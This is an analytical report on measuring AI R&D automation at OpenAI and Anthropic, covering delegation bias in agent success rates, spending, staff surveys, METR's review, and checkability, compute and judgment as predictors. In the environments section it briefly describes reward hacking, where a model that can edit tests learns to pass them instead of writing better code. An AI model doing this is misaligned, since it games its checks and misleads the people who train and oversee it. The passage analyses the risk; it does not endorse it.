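| 1 | 60% | 10% | 50 routine, 50 hard | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 60% | 10% | 90 routine, 10 hard | 55% | 35% |
| 3 | 80% | 30% | 40 routine, 100 hard | 44% | 55% |

From the first month to the second, the reported rate rises by 20 points because the team stops handing over most of the hard tasks. From the second to the third, it falls by 11 points even though the new agent is better at both kinds of task. Someone who saw only the reported rates would wrongly conclude that the new agent was worse.

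Sorting tasks by length doesn't solve this problem, because all the tasks in the example are the same length. Separate rates for routine and hard tasks would solve it in the example, but real categories always contain easier and harder cases, and researchers can choose among those too. Even the 79% for monitoring may come only from runs people felt comfortable leaving to an agent.

OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Anthropic similarly says changes in workload can make its session success rates fluctuate in the short term.

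The effect could also have hidden some progress. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. If the tasks within each time band became harder, the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much agents improved. If researchers mainly learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, the rise overstates it.

Success rates are also harder to interpret when a researcher runs several agents at once. If she gives the same task to four agents and uses the best answer, she may record one success and three failures for a task she no longer does herself. If she splits a six-hour task into three two-hour tasks, the agents may succeed at all three, but she has done the planning.

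Anthropic's index has the advantage of starting from records of the company's work, so it can include tasks that people did not delegate. OpenAI's rates give more detail about which delegated tasks fail. For this reason, Naam, who criticizes forecasts based on benchmarks, hardly uses Anthropic's data. Naam argues that the time horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly on OpenAI's real tasks from June to October than extrapolations of METR's time horizon predict. Delegation weakens that comparison, because METR gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers could give better agents harder ones, which would slow the growth of the measured horizon.

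### Spending, agent time and what staff would give up

Researchers at OpenAI hand over far more work to AI than they did in the spring. The table shows daily spending per person, calculated at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. "Researcher" includes everyone in the research organization, such as managers and people who build infrastructure.

| Month in 2026 | Median researcher | 90th percentile |
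|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

In October, each user in the top tenth spent at least $23,000 a day, while each user in the bottom half spent at most $2,400. The top tenth therefore spent at least 1.9 times as much in total as the bottom half. If the heaviest users also run the most tasks, the success rates mostly come from people who are unusually keen on agents and probably skilled at choosing tasks for them.

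List prices give a rough idea of the scale of agent compute, though they overstate what the agents cost OpenAI. Agent time also grew, from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day according to the Russian account, which counts eight hours of continuous work as a workday. Infobae dates the start of this 11-fold increase to May. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16.

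This count measures input, since an agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt still adds a full workday to it. OpenAI also found that each active experimenter was running more experiments, with a record in August, but available compute had grown substantially too. Researchers also appear to be asking each other for help less often. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts in a main support channel declined too, and OpenAI saw no sign that the questions had moved to another human-run channel. These declines are consistent with the 72% success rate on technical questions.

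OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. A separate question asked the same about their team's compute, and the median answer was 30%.

These answers imply a speed-up only under further assumptions. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, someone willing to lose 40% of the team believes that agents make the rest at least 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7 times as productive. The same calculation for the answer about compute gives 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4. Output usually grows more slowly than headcount, which would reduce the implied speed-up.

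Anthropic asked more directly in a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Under the same simple assumption, a person who believed this should be willing to give up 75% of the team. The two groups used different models in different months, but the gap is so large that the wording of the questions probably matters too. People may be more willing to claim a large gain than to give up colleagues. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower than four times.

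In a smaller OpenAI poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. This shows a strong preference for AI as an assistant, but not whether the researchers would let it choose the project.

### Who had the key ideas

OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. Those who worked on pre-training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. AI models had helped implement the ideas.

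The answers changed somewhat for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on the same day as the November report. Pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with identifying key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. But researchers in post-training and safety monitoring attributed every idea they named to people, for both models.

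It's hard to divide credit for an idea that works only after someone else has changed it. People may also remember their own contribution better than a suggestion an agent made during a long exchange. Asking about the central ideas behind a finished model leaves out ideas that failed, so the answers don't show whether Codex often proposes good ideas or proposes so many that a few succeed.

OpenAI's records of agent use fit the researchers' accounts, but they are weak evidence. In September, the company sorted the tokens its agents produced into Epoch AI's six categories, from Decide to Communicate. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share. Planning would make up a small share even if AI did all of it, because a decision about what to research takes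 a few hundred words, while the code to test it may take thousands of lines.

Staff still thought they were better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. According to Infobae, some said that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that needed careful review before anyone scaled it up. But one pre-training researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Although these researchers have direct experience of the current gap, their guesses about how long it will last are no more reliable than the other forecasts by laboratory employees.

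### Outside access and better metrics

Both companies chose what to measure and what to publish, with the partial exception of METR's review of Anthropic in November 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff, and METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

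METR estimated the pace of progress, so its result can't confirm that Claude leads 26% of the work, but the two figures do constrain each other a little. If Claude did that 26% instantly and changed nothing else, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only about 1.35. To double the pace, the other 74% would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast. The large share of work at AL3 makes this plausible, although growth in compute could also account for some of the difference.

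Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that METR had complete independence to draw its own conclusions. But Anthropic redacted much of the report, and he accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of showing others how to go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see, which is still better than relying only on Anthropic's. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'.

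*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), published months before these disclosures, proposed 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, so different ones have to make up for each other's weaknesses. The companies' figures correspond to several of the 14 metrics.

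| Proposed metric | Closest published figure |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Anthropic's next-step test |
| Staff surveys | Anthropic's poll on output; OpenAI's survey on headcount and compute |
| Distribution of compute | About 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute went to safety in one July week |
| Researcher headcount | OpenAI's documented workweeks on safety and alignment, up 77% from January to September |
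| Share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labor | OpenAI's agent spending per researcher |

OpenAI's spending figures correspond only loosely to a capital share, which is the fraction of total spending, including salaries, that goes to compute and other equipment. If a researcher costs $3,000 a day and uses $2,400 of agent compute, the capital share is 44%. Adding $10,000 a day of experiment compute would raise it to 81%. OpenAI's figures cover only the agents, so they show how heavily researchers use agents but not how much of the budget still goes to people.

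Chan and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. An average over all AI research can't show this. For example, if safety made up a fifth of all research, the index would be 26% whether Claude led 30% of capabilities work and 10% of safety work or 26% of each.

Other proposals concern oversight, such as tracking how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers divide their time, and how many defects in AI-generated work escape human review. A record of these defects would help to interpret the automation levels. When a task moves from AL3 to AL4, a person directs less of it, which could be because the AI has become more reliable or because the person has become less careful. If defects stayed constant or fell, greater reliability would be the more likely explanation.

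The best remedy for the delegation effect is a randomized trial comparing people with AI agents, which Chan and colleagues also propose. Researchers would list their upcoming tasks before deciding who should do them, then assign each one to a person or an agent by coin toss, so agents would have to attempt work that nobody would normally give them. Chan and colleagues expect this to take much more effort than a survey. It would also produce a lot of failed work, since agents would probably do considerably worse than 46% on the tasks that researchers now keep for themselves.

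## Checkability, compute cost and judgment compared

Researchers may keep a task for themselves because an agent's answer would be hard to check, because a mistake would waste an expensive run, or because they trust their own judgment more. No study scores every task on all three. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) comes closest. It rates tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether the task is novel and whether resources are limited.

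In the table below, "rated" means a study includes a question about the property or a grade for it. "Implied" means the property only influences other ratings or answers.

| Study | Checkability | Compute | Research judgment | Greatest weight on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen's interviews | Implied: a reason to rate debugging as easier | Implied: a practical obstacle to using agents | Rated, as high-level planning and analysis | Judgment |
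| Forethought's interviews | Implied: the gain from removing subtle bugs | Rated: the speed-up if experiments still take time | Rated: the gain from choosing better experiments | Experiment compute |
| Field and colleagues' interviews | Implied: few reliable labels for good ideas | Implied: a constraint on progress | Implied: having ideas is harder than carrying them out | Judgment |
| CSET's ladder | Implied: one cause of messiness | Absent | Rated, as the upper rungs | Judgment |
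| Epoch AI's task list | Absent | Absent | Rated, as several narrow tasks | Judgment |
| MLAgentBench, MLE-bench, RE-Bench | Required of every task | Fixed budget | Mostly excluded | Checkability |
| CORE-Bench, PaperBench | Required of every task | Fixed budget | Mostly supplied by the original paper | Checkability |
| Kirgis and colleagues' two projects | Supplied by expert reviewers | Fixed budget | Rated, through the reviews | Judgment |
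| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* | Required of every task | Implied: limited resources add to messiness | Implied: novelty adds to messiness | Task length |
| Anthropic's index | Absent | Absent | Implied by who directs the work | Human direction |
| OpenAI's success rates | Implied: unclear outcomes don't count | Absent from the rates | Absent from the rates | Task length |

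The ranking of checkability, compute cost and judgment depends on each study's purpose. Most interviewees were predicting what AI will be able to do, and they ranked judgment first. Forethought's researchers had to assume that AI could already do everything, which left experiment compute as the main limit. Benchmark designers ranked checkability first because they can't use a task without a score, and compute second because they pay for every attempt. These rankings are compatible, since AI could be able to do a task that is slow to produce useful results and impossible to put in a benchmark.

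### Three meanings of checkability

A result can be checkable in three senses. It is scorable if a program can grade it. It is inspectable if a person can judge it in much less time than the work takes. It is diagnosable if someone can tell whether a bad result came from a wrong idea or a faulty attempt.

Suppose the model with sparse attention makes 4% more errors than the original. That result is scorable, because a program measured it. It may not be diagnosable, because the extra errors could come from ignoring useful tokens or from a mistake in the code. No program can grade a summary of earlier attention papers well, but a researcher who knows those papers can inspect it in minutes.

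Benchmark designers need tasks that can be scored, and such tasks are also easier to train models on. Most of the worries about reliability in Owen's interviews concerned the effort of inspecting work, which affects how much time a person saves by handing over a task. P5's example of an agent reporting that a method had failed was about diagnosis. This matters especially in research, because a laboratory learns from a failed experiment only if it can trust that the failure is real.

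An extra test can sometimes make it possible to diagnose a failure. If the researcher sets the sparse function to keep every token, its output should match that of the original function, so a mismatch reveals a bug. A match rules out many bugs, but not one in the code that chooses which tokens to drop. Thinking of such a test takes judgment, and running it may take a lot of compute if the method works only at large scale.

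### Does passing the tests mean the work is usable?

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with human review of the same work. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the people who maintain the code between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see, in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points.

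METR's researchers reviewed one randomly chosen attempt at each of 15 tasks and found that all 15 attempts needed further work before a project could merge them into its code.

| Problem | Share of the 11 attempts that failed the tests | Share of the 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
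| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests were good at detecting code that didn't do its job but revealed little else about it. However, four passing attempts is a very small sample. Even if half of all passing attempts were good enough to merge, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of all four falling short.

Work that isn't ready to merge can still save time. The researchers estimated that the attempts that passed needed 26 minutes of repairs on average, a third of the 1.3 hours people had taken to do the tasks. Starting from one of these attempts would therefore save about 52 minutes, minus the time it takes to read the code and find the problems.

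A program can detect most formatting errors, yet three of the four passing attempts had formatting or typing errors. Errors that a program could catch can remain if nobody runs the check. METR suggests that project-specific instructions with good examples might partly solve the problem. Both projects had unusually high standards, so the same code might have been acceptable elsewhere.

In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) that AI models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade fixes to real software. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

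The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Human review can also be noisy, since only 68% of the work that had once been good enough passed a second review. The unusual setting may explain some of the failures, because maintainers reviewed old problems without their normal automatic checks.

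Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI warns that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers write them to confirm one specific change, not to define what every correct solution must do. METR had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and they would have accepted a patch for only one problem. With so few problems, the true share could be as high as about 19%.

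The acceptance rate appeared to improve more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 percentage points a year. But when the researchers counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. So there is little evidence that the gap is growing. METR doesn't claim that the gap reflects a basic limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt at each problem, while human developers can usually revise their work after feedback.

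Both studies suggest that agents produce less finished work than test results indicate. Because every task in both studies had tests, neither study can show that scorable tasks are easier for AI than other tasks.

### What the messiness analysis found

To learn whether checkability makes tasks easier for AI, researchers would have to compare tasks that take people equally long but differ in how clear the feedback is. The messiness analysis in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* comes closest to this comparison. The researchers scored HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on the 16 factors, chosen to reflect ways that difficult real work differs from their test tasks. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones.

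This fits what the researchers noticed in transcripts of failed attempts. Agents still had trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information on their own initiative.

Performance on the messier half of the tasks improved about as fast as on the tidier half, with no sign of a plateau. If that continues, messiness will delay automation but not prevent it. Suppose the longest tidy tasks that models can do are four times as long as the longest messy ones. If both lengths double every four months, models will reach any given length on messy tasks eight months later than on tidy ones.

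However, Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgment that all the tasks in its suite are automatically scorable, so the analysis can't show whether checkability matters. The messiness factors also include novelty and limited resources, so a messy task may be hard because it requires judgment or careful use of resources.

Company records suggest a much larger gap between test tasks and real ones. Naam calculates that agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 9 minutes. For OpenAI, the figure is about 16 minutes after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He estimates that the task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

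Some of that gap probably comes from whose working time is being estimated. When METR gave some of its own coding tasks to contractors, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If the companies' estimates assume someone who knows the work well and METR's assume a newcomer, familiarity could account for a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a factor of roughly 2 to 8 for messiness, differences in delegation and other causes.

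### Experiment compute and agent compute

The compute used by agents and the compute used by experiments limit automation in different cases. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chip-hours a month, and an agent uses 10 chip-hours to plan, code and analyze one experiment. If each experiment takes 10 chip-hours to run, the laboratory can run 1,000 a month when people do the work but only 500 when agents do it. If each experiment takes 1,000 chip-hours, switching to agents lowers the number only from 10 to 9.9.

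Agent compute is therefore a bigger problem for small experiments, which are also the ones where Forethought's interviewees expected faster coding to help most.

Interviewees treated compute as a limit on the benefit of automation, not as something that makes a task hard for AI. The participants who raised it with Owen meant agent compute, which would be especially high if agents ran their own experiments. Forethought assumed there were enough chips for the AI workers, so its answers are about experiment compute.

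One of Forethought's researchers named some work that needs few chips, such as writing better prompts, improving the software around a model, and fine-tuning. The researcher thought a shortage of talent held back fine-tuning more than a shortage of compute did. If so, automating the code for a fine-tuning experiment would help much more than automating the code for a large pre-training run. Epoch AI's task list can't show this difference because Epoch AI chose not to separate tasks by stage of model development.

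Benchmark designers fix a single compute budget in advance, such as 24 hours on one chip or $3,000 for model use. To measure how much compute matters, they would have to test agents on the same task with several budgets, including some that force agents to choose which experiments to skip. In the passage that Witkin quotes, METR admits that few of its longer tasks require careful use of a limited resource.

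Epoch AI's automation scale leaves out compute. An agent that launches an afternoon of fine-tuning gets the same level as one that launches a month-long run on thousands of chips, if people supervise both equally closely. The level is also the same whether the agent costs $20 or $20,000 to run.

Measures of time saved can also leave out experiment compute. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

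Everyone had the same task, so the delegation effect couldn't distort this comparison. But active working time excludes time spent only waiting for the computer. If each project also required four hours of waiting, the total time would fall from 12 hours to 8.4, a speed-up of only 1.4. The pilot also compared two AI models with each other, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

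### Have costly experiments held back automated research?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's review of Anthropic, which ran from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw the company's data on training and compute and found no sign that compute, data or algorithms would be a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months. But METR had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the review. thezvi points out that outsiders can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

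METR was more confident that Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from faster growth in compute. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both analyses could be partly right if the extra money went to things other than training compute, such as staff, data or running agents.

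Even if METR is right, experiments could still keep the maximum speed-up low. Suppose the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, so that AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, this is possible as long as the work that AI can't speed up, such as waiting for runs, used to take at most 1 / 1.8 ≈ 56% of the time. That work could have taken 10% of the time, which would limit AI to a speed-up of 10 unless the experiments changed, or 50%, which would lower the limit to 2 and mean that Anthropic was already close to it.

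According to Infobae, METR also warns that its estimate may exaggerate the real improvement because it relies on an index of easily verified tasks. The evidence on compute therefore has the same weakness as the evidence on checkability.

In smaller projects, agents have run into other problems before compute limited them. Only one of the three agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study ran out of money, and better decisions about how to spend it might have helped that agent too.

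### Judgment as a separate task or as part of every task

Some classifications treat judgment mainly as a separate task early in a project, when someone decides what to work on. Owen's "high-level planning" and Epoch AI's "Decide" category fit this view. The alternative view is that researchers use judgment throughout a project, because they keep having to decide what a result means and what to do about it.

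Owen's participants described planning as quick and important, which suggests that it is a separate task from coding. But he also observed that a surprising result during coding can reveal something important about the larger research question. The researcher then has to reconsider the plan while still coding, which suggests that the two overlap.

Debugging shows how hard it is to separate judgment from other work. One of Forethought's researchers noted that a "bug" could include being confused about a question, running an experiment on it, and realizing only afterwards that the question was misguided. Preventing bugs in this broad sense would take excellent judgment, much more than preventing ordinary coding errors. The researchers disagreed about how much removing bugs would help, perhaps partly because they defined "bug" differently.

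The two views lead to different task lists. If judgment is a separate task, it should have its own rows, and AI could reach AL5 on all the other rows without good judgment. If judgment is part of most tasks, it should be a column, with a rating for how much each task requires. Few tasks could then reach AL5 until AI had good judgment.

They also imply different speed-ups. Suppose a 40-hour project includes 4 hours of judgment, and agents can do everything else almost instantly. If all 4 hours come at the start, the project takes 4 hours, a speed-up of 10. If they are instead split into 48 five-minute decisions spread over the project, and the agent waits half an hour for the researcher each time, the project takes 4 hours of decisions plus 24 hours of waiting, a speed-up of only 1.4. The researcher could work on other projects while the agent waits, so her total output might rise by more.

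She could also let the agent make the decisions. If it got each one right 95% of the time, it would get all 48 right in only about 9% of projects (0.95^48 ≈ 0.09). Its chance of success would be higher than that, because many wrong decisions are harmless or easy to reverse. But an agent could choose well at almost every step and still usually need someone to notice when it has gone wrong.

Recent results mostly support the view that research requires judgment throughout. Kirgis and colleagues' agents started with reasonable ideas and failed later, when they had to decide whether weak results were enough to reject an idea. In Epoch AI's test of its own work, GPT-6 Astra spoiled an experiment by choosing a bad token limit, a small decision in the middle of the project. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists research judgment,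 experiment planning and software quality among the remaining weaknesses of OpenAI's agents.

In 2024, P6, one of Owen's participants, suggested measuring this kind of judgment by showing a model the latest error message from a project and asking what it would do next. Anthropic's next-step test used a similar idea two years later. Such tests are useful for decisions within a project but can't cover the choice of project. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind recent models, so a good task list probably needs separate rows for choosing a direction, as well as a column for the judgment that other tasks require.

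### Which property best predicts success?

Of the three properties, checkability has the best support as a predictor of AI success, but the evidence is weak. Only the messiness analysis controlled for task length when comparing tasks, and clear feedback was at most one part of what it measured. Judging by METR's time horizons and OpenAI's success rates, task length predicts success much better than any of the three properties.

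The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because models kept improving at scorable tasks while METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful. But some of the gap between scorable tasks and others may come from the grader, since people graded the designs and people can be stricter than programs. Maintainers, for example, rejected 32% of human patches that their own projects had merged.

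OpenAI's work records don't fit the pattern well. Agents did far worse on inference and serving code, much of which can be graded with tests and timers, than on communication, which is much harder to grade automatically. Task length may explain part of the gap, but being easy to grade isn't enough to make a task easy for agents.

Checkability is also difficult to separate from judgment. METR says elsewhere in the passage Witkin quotes that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for sensible value judgments. When a model does well on such a task, the reason could be either that the task is easy to check or that it requires little judgment. Most benchmark tasks use too little compute to show whether compute-heavy tasks are harder for AI.

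Separating the effects of scorability and judgment would take all four combinations in the table below.

| | A program can score the result | No program can score the result well |
|---|---|---|
| Little research judgment | Speed up a function by a specified method | Document a function in a project's usual style |
| A lot of research judgment | Raise a model's test score from 75% to 80% by any means | Design a useful new evaluation |

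Most comparisons so far are between tasks in the top-left and bottom-right cells, which differ in both properties. Tasks in the other two cells would be more informative. P6's example of raising a score from 75% to 80% is easy to grade, yet P6 expected it to be hard to automate. Owen listed a similar test under high-level planning. P7 suggested another such task, predicting from small experiments how a method will perform at large scale. A laboratory that had already done the large run could grade the prediction immediately.

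There is a little evidence for each of these cells. When agents tried to invent a new training method for Epoch AI, a task with a numerical score, their best attempts fell far short of the published method. This suggests judgment can make even a scorable task hard. In METR's 2025 comparison, three of the four attempts that passed the tests had documentation problems, which suggests agents can do badly at routine work the tests don't cover. But the two results come from different models, more than a year apart, so they can't show which property matters more.

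## Tasks on which the classifications disagree

Studies that rate the same task often use different scales. Owen called a task "easier" relative to seven others, whereas OpenAI estimated how often agents completed, without human help, the tasks researchers gave them. We can't tell whether "easier" means a completion rate above or below 43%, but both studies imply a ranking of tasks, and we can compare the rankings.

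The table below compares the ratings. Each row covers several of the tasks that Denain, Kwon and Ho rated individually, so the third column shows where Epoch AI's 2026 list would place the work instead of giving it a single level. The success rates for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and those for communication, analysis and research infrastructure come from Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026). "None" means no benchmark described earlier tests the task on its own, and a dash means there is no matching figure.

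| Task | 2024 interview rating | Category in the 2026 list | Benchmark or test result | Agents' success without help, 2026 | Match between names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | Run | None | 79% | Close |
| Debugging | Easier | Build | GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks (2026) | 72% for technical questions | Loose |
| Writing code | Easier, as prototype engineering | Build | o1 met 43% of PaperBench's code requirements (2025) | 43% for research infrastructure, 29% for environments | Loose |
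| Performance engineering | Unclear | Build and Run | 0% on MLAgentBench's two speed tasks (2024) | 25% for inference and serving code | Loose |
| Launching training runs | Unclear, as part of organizing distributed training | Run | None | 35% | Partial |
| Detailed planning | Unclear | Design | No useful evaluation designs in METR's test (2026) | — | Partial |
| Analyzing results | Harder | Analyze | Reviewers rejected both agent-run projects (2026) | 58% for analysis | Loose |
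| High-level planning | Harder | Decide | None | — | Close |
| Communication | — | Communicate | None | 69% | Loose |

Owen didn't use "unclear" as a middle score, so his order can be tested only on the tasks he rated easier or harder. Analysis is the only "harder" task with a success rate. Agents succeed more often at monitoring and technical questions than at analysis, as his order predicts, but less often at building infrastructure.

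Two studies may classify a task differently for several reasons. Models may have improved between the studies, or the studies may use the same name for different tasks. One study may rate whether AI can fully automate the task, while the other rates whether AI can assist with it. Staff may have given AI only the easy cases, and benchmark designers may have kept only the cases a program can score.

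### Where the ratings agree

The names in the two classifications match best for monitoring training runs. Owen included checking logs and detecting and resolving cluster problems, and Epoch AI's subcategory covers much the same work. Owen rated the task as easier, and it has the highest success rate in the table.

This agreement is weaker than it appears because both definitions combine noticing a fault with repairing it. Suppose 90 of 100 monitoring jobs are routine checks and 10 are repairs. If agents succeed at 85% of the checks and 25% of the repairs, their overall success rate is 79%. A laboratory that relied on that figure to leave a large run unattended would still need a person for three out of four repairs.

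Owen describes a test that would help, in which an agent decides whether a run is in a bad state and suggests a fix. A lab could build one cheaply from logs of old runs whose faults it has since identified, and score detection and repair separately.

Debugging also does well, although the match is less close. OpenAI's staff report that agents are especially good at troubleshooting internal research infrastructure, which fits the 72% for technical questions. P5's account of debugging in Owen's interviews suggests why. When a saved model wouldn't load properly, P5 would try it on a single machine, compare the result with known behavior, and then add one complication at a time. Each test gives a fairly clear answer, so an agent can work through the same sequence, although explaining an error is only part of fixing it.

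The studies agree that people still do most high-level planning. Owen rated it as harder, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that people set its research priorities. However, a company that rarely lets AI make a decision learns little about whether AI could make it, so the agreement is stronger evidence about current practice than about automatability.

### Performance engineering and serving code

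Performance engineering usually means changing a mature codebase to improve something measurable, such as its speed. P8 described the procedure as writing a correct version, timing it, finding the slow part and trying again.

The later evidence is mixed. In 2024, the best agent in MLAgentBench failed both tasks that required making a program faster. In METR's 2026 pilot, people needed much less time to speed up a fine-tuning script with Claude Fable 5 than with an older model. Yet OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code.

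OpenAI also said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve serving software and reduced the cost of serving by 20%, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. The same budget would then serve 1.25 times as many requests.

The 20% saving and the 25% success rate are compatible if people choose which of the agent's changes to keep. Suppose an agent proposes 44 changes, a quarter of them work, and each one that works reduces the cost by 2%. The 11 successful changes together leave

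0.98^11 ≈ 0.80

of the original cost, which is a saving of 20%. Engineers discard the other 33. They can do this quickly if a timer and a comparison of outputs expose the failures, and much less quickly if a fault appears only under heavy traffic. The word "helped" describes assistance, while the 25% measures work without it.

The two names also cover different work. A programmer can speed up one function on one chip and see the result immediately, but a faster serving system can still be worse for its users. For example, processing 64 requests together instead of 32 may increase a chip's total output but make each user wait longer, and timing a single function would not reveal that delay.

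Benchmarks tend to leave out this kind of difficulty. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to verify, whereas real workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks. An agent could do very well on a benchmark of writing fast functions and still have trouble changing a service that depends on them.

The choice of which serving jobs to give agents probably doesn't explain the low rate of 25%. If OpenAI's staff gave agents only the easier ones, the rate for all serving jobs would be even lower. Improvements in models don't explain it either, because the low rate is the most recent of these results.

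The differences between isolated functions and working services, and between assisted and unassisted work, can explain the conflict, but we can't tell which matters more. A separate success rate for jobs that only make existing serving code faster would help answer this. Owen's "unclear" rating is consistent with all of these results because he made no prediction that a success rate could contradict.

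### Writing code, infrastructure and environments

The low rates for building things seem to conflict more directly with the interviews. All eight of Owen's participants expected coding to be easier for AI than analysis, but OpenAI's agents did better at analysis than at building infrastructure or environments.

A task that looked easy in 2024 probably has a low success rate now because "writing code" covers different tasks. Model progress can't explain the difference, since models have improved since then. Owen's "easier" rating applies to prototype engineering, which means producing a first working version. P8 described making the example as simple as possible and trying it in a notebook, a file in which researchers run code in small pieces. Researchers can often accept such a program even if it is slow or fails on unusual input.

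Research infrastructure has to work for other people, on projects its author hasn't seen. In the sparse attention project, the prototype is one new attention function. The infrastructure might be the system that lets every team train models with any kind of attention, save them, and resume training after a fault. An agent could write the attention function correctly and still break another team's training runs by changing that system.

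A training environment can run without errors and still reward the wrong behavior. For example, if a model earns points for code that passes a set of tests and can edit those tests, training may teach it to do that instead of writing better code. Finding the flaw takes someone who thinks about how a model could cheat. Owen's list has no entry for building environments, and the closest one, creating a dataset, doesn't cover the problem of a model that acts on its surroundings.

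The difference between assistance and full automation also matters here. Owen's rating relied on better coding assistants, and an assistant can write most of a program without completing the job alone. Suppose agents write 1,000 lines of code for each of 100 jobs. Of these jobs, 43 need no changes, and a person rewrites 100 lines in each of the other 57. The agents complete 43% of the jobs without help but write about 94% of the final code (94,300 of 100,000 lines). A company can therefore report that AI writes more than 90% of its code even though agents can't complete more than half of their coding jobs without help.

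The same distinction helps reconcile two findings about creating environments. An employee at CSET's 2025 workshop was using internal tools to create about a thousand of them, yet the success rate a year later was only 29%. At that rate, an agent needs about 3,450 attempts to produce 1,000 usable environments, which a company with enough computing power can run. The employee would still have to find the bad ones or repair them.

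The 43% for infrastructure isn't comparable with o1's 43% for code in PaperBench, because PaperBench counts separate requirements and OpenAI counts whole tasks.

Some failures at OpenAI may have come from the ambiguous requests and faulty tools that Naam adjusts for, rather than from limits in the agents' coding ability. Requests for a new environment may be especially vague if the researcher hasn't decided what behavior to reward.

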